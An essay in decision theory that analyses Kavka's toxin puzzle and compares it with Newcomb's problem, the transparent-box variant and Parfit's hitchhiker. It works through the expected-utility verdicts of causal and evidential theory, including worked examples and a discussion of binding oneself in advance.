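# The toxin puzzle in updateless and functional decision theory

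## The toxin puzzle and the ideas needed to analyse it

Gregory Kavka published the toxin puzzle, a thought experiment about intention and rational choice, in 1983. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink an unpleasant toxin the following afternoon. The billionaire pays for the intention alone, before the time for drinking comes, so a person who already has the money gains nothing by drinking. Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but it is hard to see how a clear-headed person could form the intention needed to collect the money.

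Philosophers of action have mostly used the case to study what an intention is. Decision theorists, who study which choices are rational given what a person believes and wants, also ask whether the person should drink the toxin when the afternoon arrives. Theories of rational choice that agree about nearly all everyday decisions give different answers to this question.

### The offer

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a toxin that makes anyone who drinks it painfully ill for a day but does not threaten life or have lasting effects. At midnight a brain scanner detects whether the agent intends to drink the toxin the next afternoon, and the agent has no doubt that the scanner is accurate. If it detects the intention, the billionaire pays. By 10 a.m., some hours before the time for drinking, the agent can check whether the million is in her bank account. She need not drink to keep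 the money, and she is free to change her mind once she has it.

The contract also forbids the agent to arrange outside incentives to drink, such as a promise to somebody who would hold her to it, a legal agreement to give everything she owns to the political party she likes least if she fails to drink, or a hired killer with similar instructions. These are ways of binding herself, which means fixing the later act in advance. Any of them would give her a strong new reason to drink, so she could easily intend to drink, and she would then get the money and become ill. She also may not hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or make herself forget the main facts. Kavka adds that a private promise might help a person who takes pride in never releasing herself from promises to herself, but he stipulates that the agent is not like that. She has to form the intention in the ordinary way, by thinking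 about what to do and deciding.

### Why the prize seems out of reach

Her first thought is to take the million and not drink the toxin. But if she still plans this at midnight, she does not intend to drink, and the scanner will detect no intention. So she may have to drink after all, which she would gladly do for the million. Then she notices that drinking cannot earn her the money, because the transaction will be complete by 10 a.m. and she would not drink until the afternoon.

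This suggests that she could intend today to drink and then change her mind after midnight, but that plan defeats itself. If at eleven o'clock she plans to hold the intention at midnight and drop it by morning, she is planning not to drink, which is incompatible with intending to drink. At most, Kavka writes, she intends to intend. She is free to change her mind, but that freedom can benefit her only if she was not counting on it at midnight.

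Outside incentives are forbidden, and she has searched for evidence that past winners drank the toxin and found none, so she falls back on willpower, gritting her teeth and repeating that she will drink. Kavka had addressed this move five years earlier in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), where he argued that gritting one's teeth and making a pledge amounts to trying to form an intention, and that the attempt may fail. Some exceptional people might acquire a disposition to act merely by pledging, but it would not be a rational intention, because it would not come from their view of the reasons for acting.

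The earlier paper concerned nuclear deterrence. In it, a nation believes that only a sincere intention to retaliate will prevent an attack, but also that retaliating would be terribly wrong if the attack came anyway. The intention has what Kavka called autonomous effects, which do not depend on anyone carrying it out. If the intention prevents the attack, the nation never has to decide whether to retaliate, whereas an agent in the toxin puzzle who has the required intention at midnight must still decide the next afternoon whether to drink the toxin.

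### Kavka's two conclusions

Kavka proposed that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, where a reason is some feature of the act or its possible consequences that the agent values. The agent has no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to, so she cannot intend to drink it. If intentions were inner performances or commands to oneself, she could perform one at midnight. Reasons for acting constrain intention as evidence constrains belief. A large reward for believing that the moon is made of cheese would not enable anyone to believe it.

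His other conclusion was that reasons for intending can differ from reasons for acting. The prize gives the agent a strong reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink. People normally judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act is rational, and the two standards seldom conflict. Here they do, so the agent must give up the rationality of the act, the rationality of the intention, or some other part of her good sense, such as her correct belief that she can be paid without drinking.

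The conclusion about the nature of intentions has drawn more criticism. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) imagined a man called Ted. An evil genius will make Ted drink any non-fatal toxin that comes near him, unless he intentionally drinks it first. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway and may as well intend to. He has no more reason to drink than anyone else, but he also has no reason to abandon the intention, and he wins the million. According to Mele, ordinary people fail because they are confident that they will not drink, and nobody can intend to do what they are convinced they will not do.

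Ted is so strange that we may not learn much from him about people who have a real choice in the afternoon. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, accepts that Ted can win but argues that Mele's analysis is incomplete. Ted has no reason that would justify drinking, but he does have a motive that would explain it, and an ordinary agent foresees that she will have no such motive. The matter is still open, and Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, finds none of the standard explanations persuasive.

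The quarrel matters less for the theory of choice than it might seem. On any of these accounts, the ordinary agent has trouble at midnight because she foresees that she will refuse to drink in the afternoon, and she foresees this because she thinks refusing is sensible. *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* draws a related lesson from the puzzle, that it is irrational to intend an act if one knows in advance that the act will be irrational. If a sound theory of rational choice instead recommended drinking, the obstacle at midnight might disappear, because the agent could expect with good reason to drink and so could intend to.

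### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Most theories of rational choice begin from expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student argues that he should not study, because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. Suppose that passing has a utility of 100, that the effort of studying reduces utility by 10, and that studying raises the chance of passing from 40% to 80%. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and not studying has 0.4 × 100 = 40.

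The student used what decision theorists call dominance reasoning, which is choosing an option because it is better in every possible state of the world. It failed because his choice affects which state he ends up in. The difficult cases are those in which a choice is strong evidence about the state of the world but does not influence it.

Newcomb's problem is the standard example. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both.

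| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the predictor a record of 99% accuracy. If the agent uses that figure to estimate how likely the box is to be full given each choice, the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. If she reasons instead that the box is already full or empty, and that her choice cannot change the probability that it is full, then taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever that probability is.

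Two theories correspond to these two calculations. Causal decision theory holds that one should choose the act whose effects are expected to be best, and it recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory holds that one should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything one knows, and in the standard case it recommends taking only one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus and argues for taking both boxes.

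Both rules, as usually stated, assess a single act. Some newer theories assess a policy, which assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. Suppose a walker will hear a forecast of either rain or dry weather before setting out. One policy is to take the umbrella if the forecast is rain and leave it if the forecast is dry. With two forecasts and two acts, there are four policies. The walker can choose a policy the night before or wait for the forecast and then pick the best act. It makes no difference which, because the forecast does not depend on the walker's policy. In the toxin puzzle, the agent sees her bank balance before she acts. That balance depends on what the scanner found in her the night before, so the act that the best policy assigns to a balance may differ from the best act once she has seen it.

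### The numbers and the two moments of choice

Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 units and the illness −10. The scanner has a 99% chance of detecting an intention to drink the toxin when the agent has one, and a 1% chance of wrongly reporting one when the agent doesn't. This differs slightly from Kavka's version, in which the agent trusts the scanner completely. The four possible outcomes are as follows.

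| | Paid | Not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 990 | −10 |
| Refuse | 1,000 | 0 |

This table applies at two times. At midnight the prize has not been paid, and the agent's intention will very probably determine whether it is. Suppose first that she does in the afternoon whatever she intended at midnight. If she intends to drink and drinks, her expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000 − 10 = 980. If she intends to refuse and refuses, it is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, because the scanner might make a mistake in her favour. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, derives the general formulas behind these figures and notes that the scanner need not be very accurate. With a prize this large and an illness this mild, intending to drink and drinking has the higher expected utility as long as the scanner is right more than 50.5% of the time.

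An agent does better still if she sincerely intends at midnight to drink the toxin and then, to her own surprise, refuses. Her expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. This outcome makes the offer look like easy money, but by Kavka's reasoning no agent can plan it.

By the afternoon the billionaire has either paid the agent or not, and she knows which. If he has paid, refusing leaves her with 1,000 and drinking with 990. If he has not, refusing leaves her with 0 and drinking with −10. Refusing is better by 10 either way. The difficulty arises because her choices are spread over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) lists the puzzle among "autonomous benefit" cases, in which a person gains by forming an intention and not by carrying it out. If she could rely at midnight on her later self to drink, both selves would be glad of the result, since even after the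 illness she would be 990 units better off than if she had never had the offer.

Wapner concludes that his own model fails because it recommends an intention that a rational person cannot form. A narrower conclusion seems fairer. The figure of 980 applies to intending at midnight and drinking in the afternoon taken together. It shows that this combination is good to have, but leaves open whether drinking is rational when the afternoon comes. Wapner compares the puzzle to a golf swing. A golfer's follow-through cannot affect a ball that has already left the club, but a golfer who knew that she could not complete the swing could not strike the ball properly. Similarly, drinking the toxin cannot affect whether the agent wins the money, but an agent who knew that she would not drink it could not intend to. The comparison is imperfect because the golfer completes her swing in a single movement,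 while Kavka's agent can check her bank account the next morning and has to decide again in the afternoon.

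## Whether the puzzle is a form of Newcomb's problem

The toxin puzzle closely resembles Newcomb's problem, as Kavka's own agent notices. In both, someone awards or withholds a million dollars based on what they can detect about the agent, who then makes a choice that can no longer affect the award. One option is correlated with having won, but the other leaves her slightly better off whether or not she has won.

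| | Newcomb's problem | Toxin puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| What settles the prize | The predictor's forecast of her choice | The scanner's reading of her intention at midnight |
| The prize | $1,000,000 in the opaque box | $1,000,000 in her bank account |
| The act that goes with winning | Leaving the $1,000 | Drinking the toxin |
| What she gains by the other act | $1,000 | A day without illness |
| When she starts to deliberate | After the prediction | Before the scan |
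| What she knows when she acts | Not whether the box is full | Whether the billionaire has paid |

The payoffs differ only in proportion. The extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem is a thousandth of the prize, while the illness is equivalent to a loss of a hundredth of it on the figures used here. Neal notes that writers on Newcomb's problem often reduce the ratio from 1,000 to 100 or even 10. With a ratio of 100, evidential theory recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time, and Wapner's formulas give the same threshold for the scanner.

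In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) argues that the two puzzles are similar in more than their payoffs, because both show that a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. Kavka had drawn this conclusion from the toxin puzzle, and Burgess extends it to Newcomb's problem. This fits his earlier account in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), which divides the problem into two stages. In the first, the predictor has not yet gathered the information behind the prediction, so the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and she should commit to taking one box. In the second, she can no longer influence the contents, and the rational choice is to take both boxes.

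Newcomb's problem normally begins in the second stage. Neal argues that the agent must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier deliberation might influence the prediction, in which case causal and evidential theory might no longer disagree. In Kavka's story, which begins in the first stage, the agent signs the contract in the evening and deliberates until midnight, and her deliberation helps cause the scanner's result.

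Burgess's parallel raises a problem for his own advice about the boxes. If the agent expects to have no reason to take one box when the time comes, she faces the same difficulty in committing herself to it that Kavka thinks prevents her from intending to drink the toxin. In Newcomb's problem she might overcome this with a bet or a promise, but the billionaire's contract rules out such arrangements. The parallel also depends on a verdict about the second stage. Someone who thinks it rational to take one box even after the prediction will say that the agent has a reason for the act as well as for the intention. Two-boxers can therefore accept Burgess's parallel as it stands, but it gives one-boxers no new reason to think that drinking is irrational.

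### From predicting an act to detecting an intention

Newcomb's predictor forecasts what the agent will do, while the toxin puzzle's scanner detects what she intends at midnight, and the billionaire pays for that intention whether or not she later drinks. A reliable predictor therefore ties the prize directly to the act, but even with a reliable scanner, the prize correlates with drinking only to the extent that intending to drink does.

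Changing one detail of the story makes this two-part link easier to measure. In the hidden-account version, the agent has to choose whether to drink before she can find out whether the billionaire has paid. In Kavka's original story, the open-account version, she can check first.

Let *s* be the accuracy of the scanner, the same for people who have the intention and people who lack it. Let *q* be the probability that the agent intended at midnight to drink, given that she drinks in the afternoon, and let *q'* be the probability that she intended to drink, given that she refuses. An agent who drinks may have won the money in either of two ways. She had the intention and the scanner detected it, or she lacked the intention and the scanner made a mistake. The same two routes are open to an agent who refuses, with *q'* in place of *q*:

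P(paid | drinks) = *qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)

P(paid | refuses) = *q's* + (1 − *q'*)(1 − *s*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap in the chance of payment between drinkers and refusers:

gap = (2*s* − 1)(*q* − *q'*)

Drinking is evidence of having won only if neither of two factors is zero. The first depends on how much better the scanner is than a coin toss. The second is the difference between the share of drinkers and the share of refusers who had intended, the night before, to drink.

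If a scanner is right 99% of the time, and 90% of drinkers and 10% of refusers had intended to drink, the chance of payment is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892 for drinkers and 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108 for refusers. The gap is 0.784, which matches the formula's 0.98 × 0.8. A Newcomb predictor that was right 89.2% of the time would produce the same gap. That accuracy is not unusual for a Newcomb problem, and Neal cites several philosophers who set it at 90%.

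Improving the scanner would not help much. Kavka's agent trusts it completely, but setting *s* to 1 raises the gap only from 0.784 to 0.8. The gap stays below 1 because people do not always do what they intend, and a more accurate scanner cannot change that. If everyone did what they intended, *q* would be 1 and *q'* would be 0, and a 99% scanner would do exactly as well as a 99% predictor.

The hidden-account version can count as a Newcomb problem even when the gap is small. Causal and evidential theory have to disagree about it, and they do when the gap exceeds 0.01, because the extra chance of a 1,000-unit prize then outweighs the 10-unit loss from the illness. With a 99% scanner, a difference of just over one percentage point between *q* and *q'* is enough. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) makes the general point that, with high enough stakes, a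 predictor only slightly better than chance can create a Newcomb-like problem.

The derivation assumes that, among people with the same midnight intention, the scan result is independent of whether they drink. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses a type of model that makes this assumption easy to state. Each variable in the model is a function of its causes and of an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it, and the error terms are independent of one another. In the toxin puzzle, the intention is a cause of both the scan result and the act. Electrical noise might be part of the error term for the scan, and a change of heart at breakfast might be part of the error term for the act. The assumption holds if the noise is independent of the change of heart.

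Sjölander's main example is the smoking lesion, a standard case in which a genetic condition both inclines people to smoke and raises their risk of cancer. Smokers would get cancer more often than other people even if smoking were harmless. In the toxin puzzle, the midnight intention plays the role of the lesion. It contributes to both payment and drinking, so the two go together although neither causes the other. Burgess also analyses Newcomb's problem as a common-cause problem, but the common cause is not specified there, unlike in Kavka's puzzle.

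The independence assumption could fail because a half-hearted intention might be both harder to detect and easier to abandon. Payment and drinking would then be more strongly correlated than the formula implies. Sjölander's remedy for this sort of hidden factor is to add it to the model as a variable, which here would be the firmness of the intention. The assumption fails more seriously in the open-account version, where the agent can see her balance and may act on it, for instance by drinking only if the money is there. Her act then depends on the scan result as well as on her intention, and the formula no longer applies.

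### Kavka's remark about past winners

Kavka seems to have realised that his agent might try to treat the offer as a Newcomb problem, because he blocks the attempt. As midnight approaches, she remembers Newcomb's problem and looks for evidence that earlier recipients of the offer won the million if and only if they drank. Her nephew, a private investigator, discovers that she is the first person to receive it. Kavka adds in brackets that the nephew might instead find that past winners drank less often than past losers.

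If she is the first, she has no track record to go on, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem usually knows that the predictor has been right about many other people. She has to estimate *q* and *q'* from what she knows of human beings. People usually do what they intend, and someone who does not intend at midnight to drink a toxin is unlikely to drink it the next day. Rudy-Hiller observes that every available explanation of why the intention is so hard to form relies on the close link between intention and action, and the same link would make drinking evidence of payment. But she can also see why this intention might be an exception, since by morning whoever held it at midnight will have lost any motive to carry it out. Being first makes her unsure how strong the correlation is, but it does not show that there is none.

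The bracketed alternative raises a more serious problem. Suppose that 100 people have had the offer and 20 of them won. One of the winners drank the toxin (5%), and so did eight of the 80 losers (10%). So one of the nine people who drank had won (about 11%), compared with 19 of the 91 who refused (about 21%). On this record, drinking is evidence that one has not won. If the scanner is at all reliable, *q* must be smaller than *q'*, so the gap is negative. An agent with only this record to go on has no reason to drink, whether she considers the effects of drinking or what it is evidence for.

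Either record is compatible with Kavka's rules, which specify how the scanner responds to intentions but not how often people carry them out. The description of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, includes a correlation between the choice and the prize, and without it there would be no reason to hesitate over taking both boxes. Kavka's agent would still have to work out how to form the intention by midnight even if payment and drinking were uncorrelated.

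### What the agent knows about her own intention

A correlation that holds across many people may not hold for one person who knows something special about herself. One of Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem is that nothing the agent knows should change her estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right, given her choice. That includes private facts about her character and history, and what she knows about how her deliberation is going.

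To show how the condition can fail, Neal uses a story from *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hefer and Viger, 2019), which imagines Newcomb's problem as a game show. An oracle, Cassandra, interviews the contestants and predicts their choices with 99% accuracy. The second contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and Cassandra asked her only about that. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal replies that she could have worked out that it was empty before choosing, because she knew that philosophy graduate students overwhelmingly favour taking both boxes and that Cassandra had nothing else to go on.

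Kavka's agent may be even better placed to work out the result, because the scanner examined her own mind and she may remember what she intended. If she is certain that she intended to drink, *q* and *q'* are both 1 and the gap is zero. In that case she is also 99% sure that she has won, so hiding the account from her makes little difference. Spohn (2012) treats the two cases in parallel in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. He credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the corresponding point about the boxes, that once a person is aware of her own decision, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

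So the hidden-account version corresponds to the original Newcomb's problem only if the agent is unsure what she intended at midnight. If she had only braced herself to drink the toxin by then, she might well wonder the next day whether that counted as an intention. Whether she drank it that afternoon would then be evidence of what she had intended.

The strength of that evidence depends on how sure she already is. Suppose people do what they intended nine times out of ten, whether they intended to drink or to refuse, and the scanner is right 99% of the time.

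| Her confidence, before acting, that she had intended to drink | *q* | *q'* | Gap in the chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.784 |
| 90% | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| 99% | 0.999 | 0.917 | 0.081 |
| 99.9% | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.009 |

If an agent thinks it equally likely that she had the intention or didn't, the gap is 0.784, as worked out earlier. At 99% confidence the gap is about a tenth of that, still well above the 0.01 at which causal and evidential decision theory begin to diverge. It falls below that threshold only when she is about 99.9% sure. On these figures, the hidden-account version remains a Newcomb problem for anyone with even slight doubts about her own midnight intention.

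### The open account, the transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

In the open-account version, once the agent has seen her balance, nothing she does can be evidence about whether the billionaire paid, so the gap is zero for all values of *s*, *q* and *q'*. The case is therefore a poor match for the original Newcomb's problem and much closer to the transparent variant, in which the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses.

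Yudkowsky and Soares take their version of the transparent Newcomb problem from Gary Drescher's work. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees two full boxes and has to decide whether to leave the $1,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives essentially the same rule.

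The rule has to specify what the agent will see. Neal discusses looser variants in which the predictor only forecasts whether she will take one box or two. In one, from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, she opens the opaque box and takes whatever is in it, then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. The order of events is the same as in Kavka's story, but Neal objects that such variants are not entirely coherent. An agent might take both boxes if she finds the million and only one if she does not. If the predictor forecasts one box, she finds the million and takes both, and if it forecasts two, she finds nothing and takes one, so neither forecast can be correct. Drescher's rule avoids this problem because it concerns only what she would do in front of two full boxes.

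The toxin puzzle also avoids this problem, because the scanner only has to detect an intention, not predict an act. It can correctly detect that someone has the intention to drink the toxin at midnight, even if she is so contrary that finding the money would make her refuse.

The two cases still differ slightly. Drescher's predictor rewards people who would leave the $1,000 in one particular situation, whereas the billionaire rewards an intention to drink the toxin that isn't conditional on having won. Kavka stresses this because he wanted to show that his conclusions about deterrence also held for unconditional intentions. An agent who trusts the scanner completely can ignore the difference, because she is certain that she will have the money if she has the intention.

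The other close relative of the open-account version is Parfit's hitchhiker, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's telling, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city, on condition that she withdraws $1,000 from a cash machine there and hands it over. The driver cannot enforce the payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. If the driver believes her and takes her to the city, she must then decide whether to pay for a rescue that has already happened.

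| | Open-account toxin puzzle | Transparent Newcomb problem | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent already has | A million in the bank | A million in plain view | Safety in the city |
| What remains for her to do | Drink the toxin | Leave $1,000 behind | Pay the driver $1,000 |
| What the benefactor relied on | Her intention at midnight | A forecast of what she would do on seeing two full boxes | The honesty of her statement that she would pay |

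Yudkowsky and Soares describe leaving the $1,000 in the transparent problem as "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver, and functional decision theory recommends both. To show the equivalence, they restate the driver's rule as helping if and only if she predicts that the agent will pay on reaching the city. Predicting payment differs from detecting lies. A hitchhiker who sincerely means to pay but later changes her mind at the cash machine told no lie in the desert, so a driver who could detect every lie would still pick her up, while a driver who could predict perfectly would refuse.

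Yudkowsky and Soares assume that agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory are clever enough to know in the desert what they will do in the city. Such agents cannot honestly say that they will pay if they are going to refuse. In the toxin puzzle, the same assumption would mean that everyone who intended to drink did drink. The three cases have the same structure for agents who know themselves this well. For anyone else, the hitchhiker is closer to the toxin puzzle than to the transparent boxes, because the driver and the scanner both respond to the agent's state of mind at the time.

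The hitchhiker also has an obligation that Kavka's agent lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest one possible reason why some philosophers would pay the driver and yet take both transparent boxes: refusing to pay betrays a person who saved the agent's life. Kavka's billionaire has told the agent that she need not drink the toxin, and nobody benefits if she does. An argument for drinking it once the million is in the bank therefore cannot appeal to gratitude or to keeping a promise.

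## What causal and evidential theories advise at midnight and in the afternoon

### Why causal theory refuses the toxin

By the time the agent has to drink, nothing she does can affect whether the billionaire pays. Causal decision theory therefore assesses both of her acts with the same probability of payment, *p*:

Drinking: *p* × 990 + (1 − *p*) × (−10) = 1,000*p* − 10

Refusing: *p* × 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 1,000*p*

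Refusing is better by 10 units whatever *p* is. In the open-account version she has seen her balance, so *p* is 1 or 0, while in the hidden-account version it may be anywhere in between. For example, if she thinks there is an even chance that she had the intention at midnight, *p* is 0.5, so drinking is worth 490 and refusing is worth 500.

The dominance reasoning that misled the student about his exam is sound here, because drinking the toxin does not raise the chance of payment.

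The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports two-boxing with the example of a friend who knows what is in the opaque box and can signal which choice would be better. The same argument applies to the hidden account. Suppose the agent has a friend at the bank who can see her balance. The friend will advise her not to drink whether or not the million is there. The agent knows this in advance, so she can follow the advice without receiving it, even if the friend does not exist. People usually need expected utility because they do not know which act is best in light of all the facts, but in this case the agent does know.

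The argument against drinking the toxin holds even if the scanner is perfect. Some one-boxers hold that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is certain to be right, the agent is choosing between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a person who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both. Likewise, an agent who trusts the scanner completely and finds the million in her account would do better by not drinking.

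Her beliefs about causes matter. Wapner remarks that someone with an irrational belief in backward causation might intend to drink the toxin, and would have a far better chance of getting the million than a rational person. On the present figures, even a weak belief would be enough for drinking to be rational under causal theory. If the account is hidden and she assigns more than a 1% probability to drinking turning a non-payment into a payment, the expected gain exceeds the 10 units she would lose to the illness. Kavka's agent tries to talk herself into a belief of this kind and fails.

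### Reasoning back to midnight

An agent who will face several choices can work out the last one first and treat the result as a fact when she considers the earlier ones. At midnight Kavka's agent knows that she will have the same values and follow the same theory the next day, so she expects to refuse the toxin. If nobody can intend to do what they are convinced they will not do, intending to drink it is not one of her options, however valuable the intention would be.

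Spohn represents this standard causal account in a diagram of what influences what. Drinking affects how the agent feels afterwards, and the scanner's reading determines the reward, but drinking does not influence the reading. He then adds the agent's decision to the diagram and places it in the afternoon. A decision made that late can cause her to drink but cannot influence the scanner, so the only rational decision is to refuse, and the intention to drink is difficult or impossible to form. This conclusion depends on when she decides. Spohn's revised causal theory moves the decision to before midnight and therefore recommends drinking.

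Causal theory would recommend intending to drink if the agent could simply choose to have that intention. Suppose she had a pill that would produce the intention at midnight and leave her free to choose again in the afternoon, although Kavka's contract rules out such devices. The intention causes the payment, so the payment counts as an effect of taking the pill. If *d* is the probability that she would then drink, taking the pill is worth 0.99 × 1,000 − 10*d*. That is at least 980, compared with 10 for an agent who intends to refuse and does. According to causal theory, she should therefore take the pill even if she is sure that it will lead her to drink.

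Even an unreliable method of forming the intention would be worth trying. Suppose that gritting her teeth produces the intention with probability *t*, and that she would refuse the toxin in the afternoon either way. Her chance of payment is then 0.01 + 0.98*t*, and her expected utility is 10 + 980*t*. A 2% chance of success adds 19.6 units, nearly twice the disutility of the illness. The panicked muttering in Kavka's story is therefore sensible by causal standards, as long as it has some chance of working.

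If the agent has no chance of forming the intention, she can be paid only if the test of her intention makes a mistake. In Wapner's version, she must choose what to say about her intention, and a lie detector tests her statement. In his example, the detector catches 80% of lies and correctly passes 90% of true statements. A person who does not intend to drink has an expected payoff of $100,000 if she admits it and $200,000 if she lies. Wapner advises her to lie, though she probably won't be paid either way.

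### The price of binding

If the contract allowed the agent to bind herself, she would expect to drink the toxin and could intend to. Her expected utility would then be 980, compared with 10 if she is unbound and refuses, so a causal agent would pay up to 970 units to be bound, or $970,000 if 1,000 units correspond to a million dollars. If she had to pay only after winning, she would accept a fee of up to nearly 980 units, because she would not owe it in the 1% of cases where the scanner missed her intention.

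She could bind herself for much less than that. If she signed an agreement to forfeit some amount for failing to drink, then in the afternoon she would compare that loss with the 10 units she loses from the illness. Any forfeit above 10 units, or $10,000, would make her drink, so she would never pay it. The arrangements that Kavka lists, such as hiring a killer, are far stronger than they need to be. A modest contract would raise her expected utility from 10 to 980, which is why the billionaire has to forbid contracts of every size.

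The agent who would have paid 970 units at eleven o'clock to be bound would pay up to 10 units the next morning, after the scan, to be released. If she foresaw that she could buy her release for less than 10, she would expect to do so and then refuse the toxin, and the arrangement would not help her form the intention. A binding arrangement therefore has to be one that she cannot cheaply undo, as Kavka recognised when he specified a promise to somebody who would not later release her from it.

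### Wanting to be bound and refusing when free

The causal theorist sees no inconsistency in paying $970,000 to make sure of doing something one regards as irrational, because the agent is assessing two different acts by the same standard. Binding herself before midnight causes her to be paid, while drinking the next afternoon only makes her ill.

Schwarz develops this reply for Newcomb's problem in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. It is uncontroversial that a person who knows about the problem before the prediction should commit herself to taking one box if she can. Schwarz understands such a commitment as turning one's future self into an automaton. When the time comes, she takes one box by carrying out her plan, without making a decision. In Schwarz's view, a rational person might therefore end up taking one box, even though nobody can rationally decide to do so.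 By the same reasoning, a bound agent in the toxin puzzle may drink without violating causal theory, because she has no choice left for the theory to assess. An agent who is still free to choose in the afternoon should refuse.

Turning oneself into an automaton suits Newcomb's problem better than Kavka's, because the predictor only has to foresee what the agent will do, while the scanner has to detect an intention. Someone who hires a nurse to pour the toxin down her throat expects to swallow it but may not intend to drink it. A forfeit for not drinking avoids this difficulty because she still chooses, and has an ordinary reason to drink. If she turns herself into an automaton instead, the prize depends on whether the plan she adopts at midnight counts as an intention. It probably does, since she has decided to drink and will not reconsider.

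In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) distinguishes two abilities that people call binding. One is having an extra option, an act now that fixes what happens later. The other is willpower, the ability to make a plan and always carry it out. In the toxin puzzle, only the extra option helps someone who consistently follows causal theory. Willpower would let her stick to a plan to drink the toxin, but causal theory forbids drinking it, so she would no longer be following the theory when she drank.

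Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, whose work Meacham examines, use such cases to defend standard decision theory in general. In one, Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. Each piece is worth having, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. No single piece makes the difference, so she takes every one and is expelled. She would have done very well if she could have bound herself to stop after some finite number. The three philosophers conclude that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that the theory of choice is not at fault. The toxin puzzle fits this description, because a causal agent who can bind herself gets 980.

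Meacham rejects the defence. He compares it to excusing a theory's bad results because agents who could choose at random would avoid them, which he thinks is no excuse when the agents cannot. His objection has some force against using the defence here. Kavka's agent cannot bind herself, and the fact that she would do well if she could does not settle what she should do when she can't. Causal theory still advises her to refuse. Whether her predictable failure to get the money counts against that advice is a separate dispute.

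The case for wanting to be bound is at least clearer in the toxin puzzle than in the standard Newcomb's problem, where the agent learns of the prediction only after the predictor has made it. She would have had to make herself a one-boxer in advance, without knowing that she would ever meet such a predictor. Schwarz doubts that this would be wise, because she might instead be rewarded for the opposite disposition. In his example, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. Kavka's agent does not have to guess what kind of test she will face, because she knows the exact terms by the evening, hours before midnight.

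The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theorists can concede that a two-boxer failed to prepare rationally for Newcomb's problem and still hold that two-boxing is rational for someone already in her position. Kavka's agent may not have made even that mistake, because the contract forbids the preparations that would have worked.

### Evidential theory and the bank balance

In the open-account version, the agent already knows whether the billionaire has paid. Drinking gives her no further evidence about the payment and loses her 10 units, so evidential decision theory advises against it, just as it advises taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem when both are transparent.

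Anyone who thinks that the agent should drink in Kavka's original story therefore needs a different theory. Many people's reasons for taking one box may not be evidential. Schwarz reports that many one-boxers in an undergraduate class agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes were transparent. They were arguing from the benefits of being committed to one box, and that kind of argument also supports drinking the toxin.

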